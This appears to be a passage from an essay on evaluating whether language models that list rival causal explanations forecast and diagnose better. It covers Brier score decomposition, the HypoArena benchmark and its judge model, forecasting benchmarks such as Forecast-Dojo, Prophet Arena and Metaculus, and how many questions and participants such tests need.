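All four methods should get the same evidence and the same number of tokens. If a list of rivals takes 4,000 tokens, the vote gets four chains of 1,000 and the single answer gets up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning. Otherwise a gain might come only from longer reasoning. In spring 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus ran eight pairs of forecasting bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, and the bot that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. Models don't always use their full token budget, so the evaluator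 should record the tokens actually used and repeat the test at two or three budgets.

Two controls are also necessary. The first is a prompt for an equally long response that develops a single explanation in detail and proposes a check. If this response does as well as one that lists competing explanations, the competing explanations weren't what helped. The second is another copy of the original model, trained on the same questions with ordinary RLVR, since training on those questions could improve the answers by itself.

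### What each measure catches and misses

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | A wrong first answer | Overconfidence, and everything below the first answer |
| Coverage | A list without the right explanation | Bad weights and padding |
| Brier score | Wrong answers and bad probabilities together | Which of the two went wrong |
| Calibration | Probabilities that are too high or too low | A model that gives every case the same probability |
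| Discrimination | Failure to tell likely cases from unlikely ones | Probabilities that are all too extreme |
| Number of distinct causal models | Paraphrases that pose as alternatives | Whether any of them is true |
| Separation by the proposed check | A check that cannot decide anything | A check that only separates two false explanations |

These measures can rank the same models differently. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models search tools and asked them to forecast events. GPT-5.5 picked the right outcome slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (57.7 against 56.4 percent), but GPT-5.6 Sol had the better Brier score (0.554 against 0.564 on Brier's original scale).

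An example in *FutureSim* (2026) shows the weakness of coverage. The question is who will win the Super Bowl, and the correct answer is the Seattle Seahawks. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors, so a forecaster who declines to answer gets 0. A list that gives Seattle 0.55, the Chiefs 0.25 and the 49ers 0.10 scores 0.725. A list that gives Seattle 0.15 and the Chiefs 0.55 scores below 0. Coverage counts both lists as successes because both include Seattle.

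The Brier score on yes-or-no questions can be split into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Suppose half of 100 events happen. A model gives a probability of 0.9 to 50 of them, of which 40 happen, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 10 happen. Its probabilities are off by 0.1 in both groups, so the calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. The events in the two groups happen at rates of 0.8 and 0.2, each 0.3 away from the overall rate of 0.5, so discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate and is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The Brier score is therefore 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17.

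Li, Li and Cong (2026) apply this split to a Claude Opus model in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*. The model's Brier score improved from 0.207 on events from before the end of its training data to 0.193 on later events. Its discrimination, or ability to tell events that happen from those that don't, fell from 0.048 to 0.034. The score improved anyway because the model's probabilities were better calibrated and because the later events had a more lopsided mix of outcomes, which makes them easier to score well on.

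Separating calibration from discrimination matters because a prompt for alternatives could improve the Brier score just by making the model less confident in everything. If a model assigns 0.9 to answers that are right 70 percent of the time, its expected score is 0.25. Assigning 0.7 instead lowers that to 0.21 without any better understanding of causes. To rule this out, the evaluator can measure how overconfident the single answers are on a separate set of questions and correct for it. If the answers given after listing alternatives still score better than the corrected single answers, and the gain is in discrimination, the list has probably added some insight.

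To count distinct causal models, someone who can't see the weights writes down what each explanation predicts for a fixed set of observations. Explanations with identical predictions count as one. The same predictions also show how informative the proposed check is. Suppose the odds are 2 to 1 for the new software over the backup. If the software explanation gives a 5 percent chance that the old servers are failing and the backup explanation gives a 95 percent chance, checking those servers provides an expected 0.65 bits of information. Checking the eight updated servers provides none, because both explanations predict that they are failing.

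Before any outcome is known, evaluators can also check for contradictions, such as probabilities for mutually exclusive causes that add up to more than 1. This check is easy to run, but consistent probabilities can still be inaccurate. In one experiment in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), three measures of contradiction fell by 79 to 87 percent, while the Brier score improved by less than 3 percent, from 0.152 to 0.148.

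### HypoArena

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 cases that tests how well models turn inconclusive evidence into hypotheses. In 625 cases, drawn from research papers in biomedicine, machine learning and social science, the model proposes one hypothesis and a plan for testing it. In the other 363, drawn from company filings, reports on computer outages and official accident investigations, the model can propose any number of hypotheses.

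The researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite each source document to describe the case as it stood before anyone had reached a conclusion. The rewrite kept facts such as times, readings and equipment but left out the verdict. An auditing agent checked the drafts for leaks of the verdict and sent faulty ones back. GPT-5.4 also extracted a reference set of hypotheses from the full document, which the tested models never saw. Experts checked 60 cases, and 92 percent passed on every criterion. But the outage reports have no cut-off date, so a model might remember a famous outage.

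A judge model, Seed 2.0 Pro, compared the models' hypotheses in pairs, judging each pair in both orders. It assessed whether each hypothesis rests on facts in the case, goes beyond restating them, and is supported by the evidence. It also assessed the whole set for breadth, distinctness and usefulness for further investigation. A statistical model turned the verdicts into ratings, with 1500 as the starting point.

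Zhong and colleagues also tested a version in which each model could choose from twelve structured techniques, including ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. The table gives the ordinary ratings and the average change when the models could use the techniques. They calculated that change by ranking both versions together.

| Model | Rating | Change where one hypothesis is required | Change where several are allowed |
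|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1654 | +4 | +11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1653 | −101 | −15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1631 | −11 | +24 |
| Reference hypotheses | 1591 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1583 | −12 | +29 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1582 | −34 | +72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1535 | −54 | −34 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 1509 | −18 | +18 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1499 | −31 | +36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1485 | −69 | −10 |
| GLM-5 | 1464 | −7 | +22 |
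| MiniMax M2.5 | 1424 | −40 | +29 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1422 | +10 | +42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1394 | −12 | +24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1346 | −35 | −21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1290 | +33 | +144 |

The top three models each won about 71 percent of their comparisons, and Kimi K2.5 won 9 percent. Newer versions of the leading models have come out since.

Over all six fields, the techniques made almost no difference on average, with nine models improving and six getting worse. But where a field allowed several hypotheses, eleven of the fifteen models improved, and the average gain across all fifteen was 25 points. Twelve models got worse where they had to settle on one hypothesis, with an average loss of 25 points. Judging by the win rates, a 25-point difference corresponds to a change of about five percentage points in win rate.

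One possible reason is that some models produced a rich analysis but then gave too narrow an answer, as Zhong and colleagues saw in several of the logs. The gains are also hard to interpret. The techniques involve extra steps, so the two versions didn't use the same number of tokens, and the models picked their own techniques, so the ratings don't show the effect of ACH alone. The ratings are at least consistent with the trials on people, in which ACH made analysts more thorough but not more accurate.

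### What a judge model can reward wrongly

The judge ranked the models much as human experts did in 1,500 comparisons, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.99 in finance and 0.96 in social science, but only 0.67 in biomedicine, where the experts ranked one model sixth and the judge ranked it fifteenth. Each field had only two or three experts, and none of them judged outages or accidents. A second judge model, MiMo V2 Pro, produced a similar ranking but agreed with the first on just 66 percent of individual verdicts. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence, even if the average over hundreds is stable.

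Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they reward the right thing. The HypoArena judge rates how plausible a set of hypotheses looks, not whether it contains the true cause, so a confident, well-argued mistake could beat a correct explanation with weaker evidence. For the accident cases, the reference set can't be used to check for the true cause either, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to approach each case from a different angle than the official finding.

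The judge's instructions also favour a few well-grounded hypotheses over many loosely grounded ones, and they require the judge to find the weakest hypothesis in each set. This discourages padding but penalises a model for including an unlikely explanation that turns out to be right.

Distinct hypotheses may also be compatible. The prompt for the accident cases lists mechanisms, failed safeguards, human error and weak management as possible places to look, and all of these can play a part in the same accident. For the payment fault, a model could write that the new software overloads the database, that nobody tested it under heavy load, and that the alarm came too late. A judge could count these as three distinct directions, although they are all parts of one causal model.

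The results also depend on the judging format. When the same judge scored each set separately from 1 to 5, every entry averaged between 4.00 and 4.85, and the reference hypotheses came first. In the paired comparisons they came eighth of 31. GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage, since it prepared the cases it then competed on.

An evaluator can test a judge before relying on it by giving it pairs of explanation sets in which the better set is known. One pair might contain three explanations with different predictions and three wordings of a single explanation. Another could contain a brief statement of the true cause and a more detailed statement of a false one. A third could contain two identical lists, with a paragraph of padding added to one. If the judge often picks the wrong set, its verdicts on real responses aren't very reliable.

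### Forecasts with known outcomes

Forecasts of real events can be scored against the outcome, without a judge. But if the event has already happened, the model may know the result from its training data. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 without search on past events. The model got 69 percent of the questions right overall, and 53 percent of those that opened after its training data ended. The later questions may have been harder, but recall probably explains much of the gap.

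Live questions avoid this leakage but take weeks or months to resolve. Prophet Arena, the benchmark behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), adds 20 live events a day from a betting market. All models get the same news and current market prices, so differences between their forecasts come from judgment, not search. Yang and colleagues leave out forecasts made in the last three hours, when fresh news matters more than reasoning.

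On 1,367 events, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. Since the models could see the market prices, they could nearly match the market by copying it. Calibration alone is not enough to judge the forecasts, since Llama 4 Scout was better calibrated than the market, with an average gap of 0.060 against 0.069, but had a much worse Brier score of 0.219. Sports made up 76 percent of the events, and they provide little evidence of how well a model explains falling sales.

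Forecast-Dojo replays past events instead. It combines 1,568 events from the betting market Polymarket with 18.8 million dated news articles, and at each step the model can search only articles from before the forecast date. Ye and colleagues tested twelve models on 230 events from after the models' training data ended. Search tools improved every model's Brier score, but the market still did better than all of them, scoring 0.498 against 0.546 for the best model. The models never saw the market's prices in this test. Replaying events gives immediate feedback and lets researchers rerun the same question with a new method, so it suits the four-way comparison. However, the article dates must be correct, because a single misdated article can reveal the outcome.

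Ye and colleagues also trained a smaller model to imitate a larger one's research and forecasts. Its Brier score on later events improved from 0.924 to 0.749, which is slightly better than the 0.771 scored by giving every outcome the same probability. The trained model also used its tools 3.7 times per forecast, up from 1.4, so some of the gain may come from doing more research.

The most direct comparison with people comes from Metaculus, where a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a statistical tie (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). For an event that happens, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the professionals', so if the professionals say 60 percent, the bots trail by 0.26 points when they say 59.8. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual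 bot. The professional team had led by 20 points in spring 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026 (Wilson, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion.

### Do rival causal models make the difference?

None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of using several causal models. Prophet Arena compares different language models on the same evidence, and Metaculus compares whole systems with people. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots already asks for one scenario in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't, but both scenarios can follow from a single causal model. All of these bots also get that prompt, so there is no group without it for comparison.

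In a Metaculus survey of about 40 bots, those that used scenario analysis, criticised their own forecasts or combined several forecasts scored slightly lower than the others. This evidence is weak because none of the differences was statistically significant and the bots differed in many other ways, including the models they ran on.

In Forecast-Dojo, some runs let the model carry a notebook of its current beliefs, evidence and open questions from one date to the next. The notebook cut research costs by a median of 24 percent for the five proprietary models, but it improved forecasts for only six of the twelve models and worsened them for the rest. The notebook holds one running assessment, so these runs don't test rival explanations either.

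Chi and colleagues come closest to testing whether the judgments are better. They had six models answer questions with and without first drawing a causal graph of the events that might lead to the outcome.

| | Without a causal graph | With a causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 58.7% right | 56.6% right |
| Search | 68.8% right | 64.4% right |

With search, all six models did worse when they drew a graph, while without search three did better and three did worse. Each average covers 525 results from only 120 questions, so the drop may be partly chance, but there is no sign that the graphs helped. Under a strict matching rule, the graphs contained only about 10 percent of the events that looked most important in hindsight, even with search.

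This is evidence against assuming that explicit causal reasoning improves forecasts. It doesn't settle whether competing causal models help, because each language model produced only one graph. A direct test would add two conditions that use the same number of tokens: one with two graphs that disagree about some event before the outcome, and one with a single graph that has twice the detail.

### How many questions it takes

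Small test sets can't detect the expected gains. Suppose listing rival causal models improves the Brier score by an average of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions. With n questions, the standard error of the average improvement is 0.10/√n, and the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

On 200 questions the standard error is 0.0071, so the interval runs from −0.004 to 0.024 and includes zero. On 400 questions it runs from 0.0002 to 0.0198, which only just excludes zero. Even then, a real gain of 0.01 would pass the test only about half the time, because the measured average will often come out lower. To detect it 80 percent of the time takes

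(2.8 × 0.10 / 0.01)² = 784 questions.

A standard deviation of 0.10 is probably optimistic. When Li and colleagues compared pairs of models on 1,152 to 1,502 questions each, their intervals implied standard deviations of roughly 0.13 to 0.21. The standard deviation may be smaller when comparing two prompts to the same model, but a pilot run should measure it. The table shows how many questions are needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain.

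| Standard deviation of the differences | Gain of 0.01 | Gain of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 784 | 196 |
| 0.16 | 2,007 | 502 |
| 0.21 | 3,457 | 864 |

These numbers apply if all methods answer the same questions and the evaluator compares the methods question by question, which removes most of the noise from some questions being harder than others. The questions must also be independent. Forecast-Dojo has 797 forecasts made at different dates, but they cover only 230 events. Three forecasts about one election share its outcome, so they provide much less information than forecasts about three elections.

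### New subjects and real readers

A model may learn to handle the kinds of question it trained on without learning anything more general. The evaluator should therefore keep whole subjects out of the training set. For example, a model trained on simulated machines and server faults could be tested on shop sales and medical cases. Intermediate cases also help, such as a familiar machine with new names and a familiar-looking machine with a new kind of rule. If the model still outperforms its RLVR twin with the new names but not with the new rule, it has learned a set of rules instead of a way of comparing explanations.

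The results should appear separately for each subject. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 on 34 questions about geopolitics and 0.205 on 243 about sports. Over all subjects, the largest difference between any two Claude models was 0.009, so a change in the mix of questions could easily hide the effect of a method. An average can also hide opposite effects, as with the HypoArena techniques.

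Better probabilities are useful only if they lead to better decisions. Yang and colleagues calculated the return from betting a dollar on each question according to a model's forecasts. GPT-5, the best of the five models they highlight, would have returned 94 cents. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned slightly more than Grok 4 (88 against 86 cents) despite a worse Brier score, although that difference could be luck. The bets follow a formula, so they measure what the forecasts are worth to someone who uses them mechanically, whereas people may misread a report or ignore it.

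Testing whether the judgments are better takes an experiment with readers. The evaluator gives participants the evidence about a fault and randomly assigns each one a report from one of the four methods, or no report. Participants choose what to do first, and the evaluator scores each choice by how long the repair takes. The evaluator should separately count the people who ignored a correct report and those who followed a wrong one, since a more persuasive report could reduce the first number and raise the second. If each person makes one decision, detecting a rise in good decisions from 60 to 70 percent takes about 356 people per group.

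Reading time should count towards the total. For the payment fault, comparing the servers first is 2.4 minutes faster on average than reinstalling the old software straight away, so a report that takes three minutes longer to read would leave the shop worse off.
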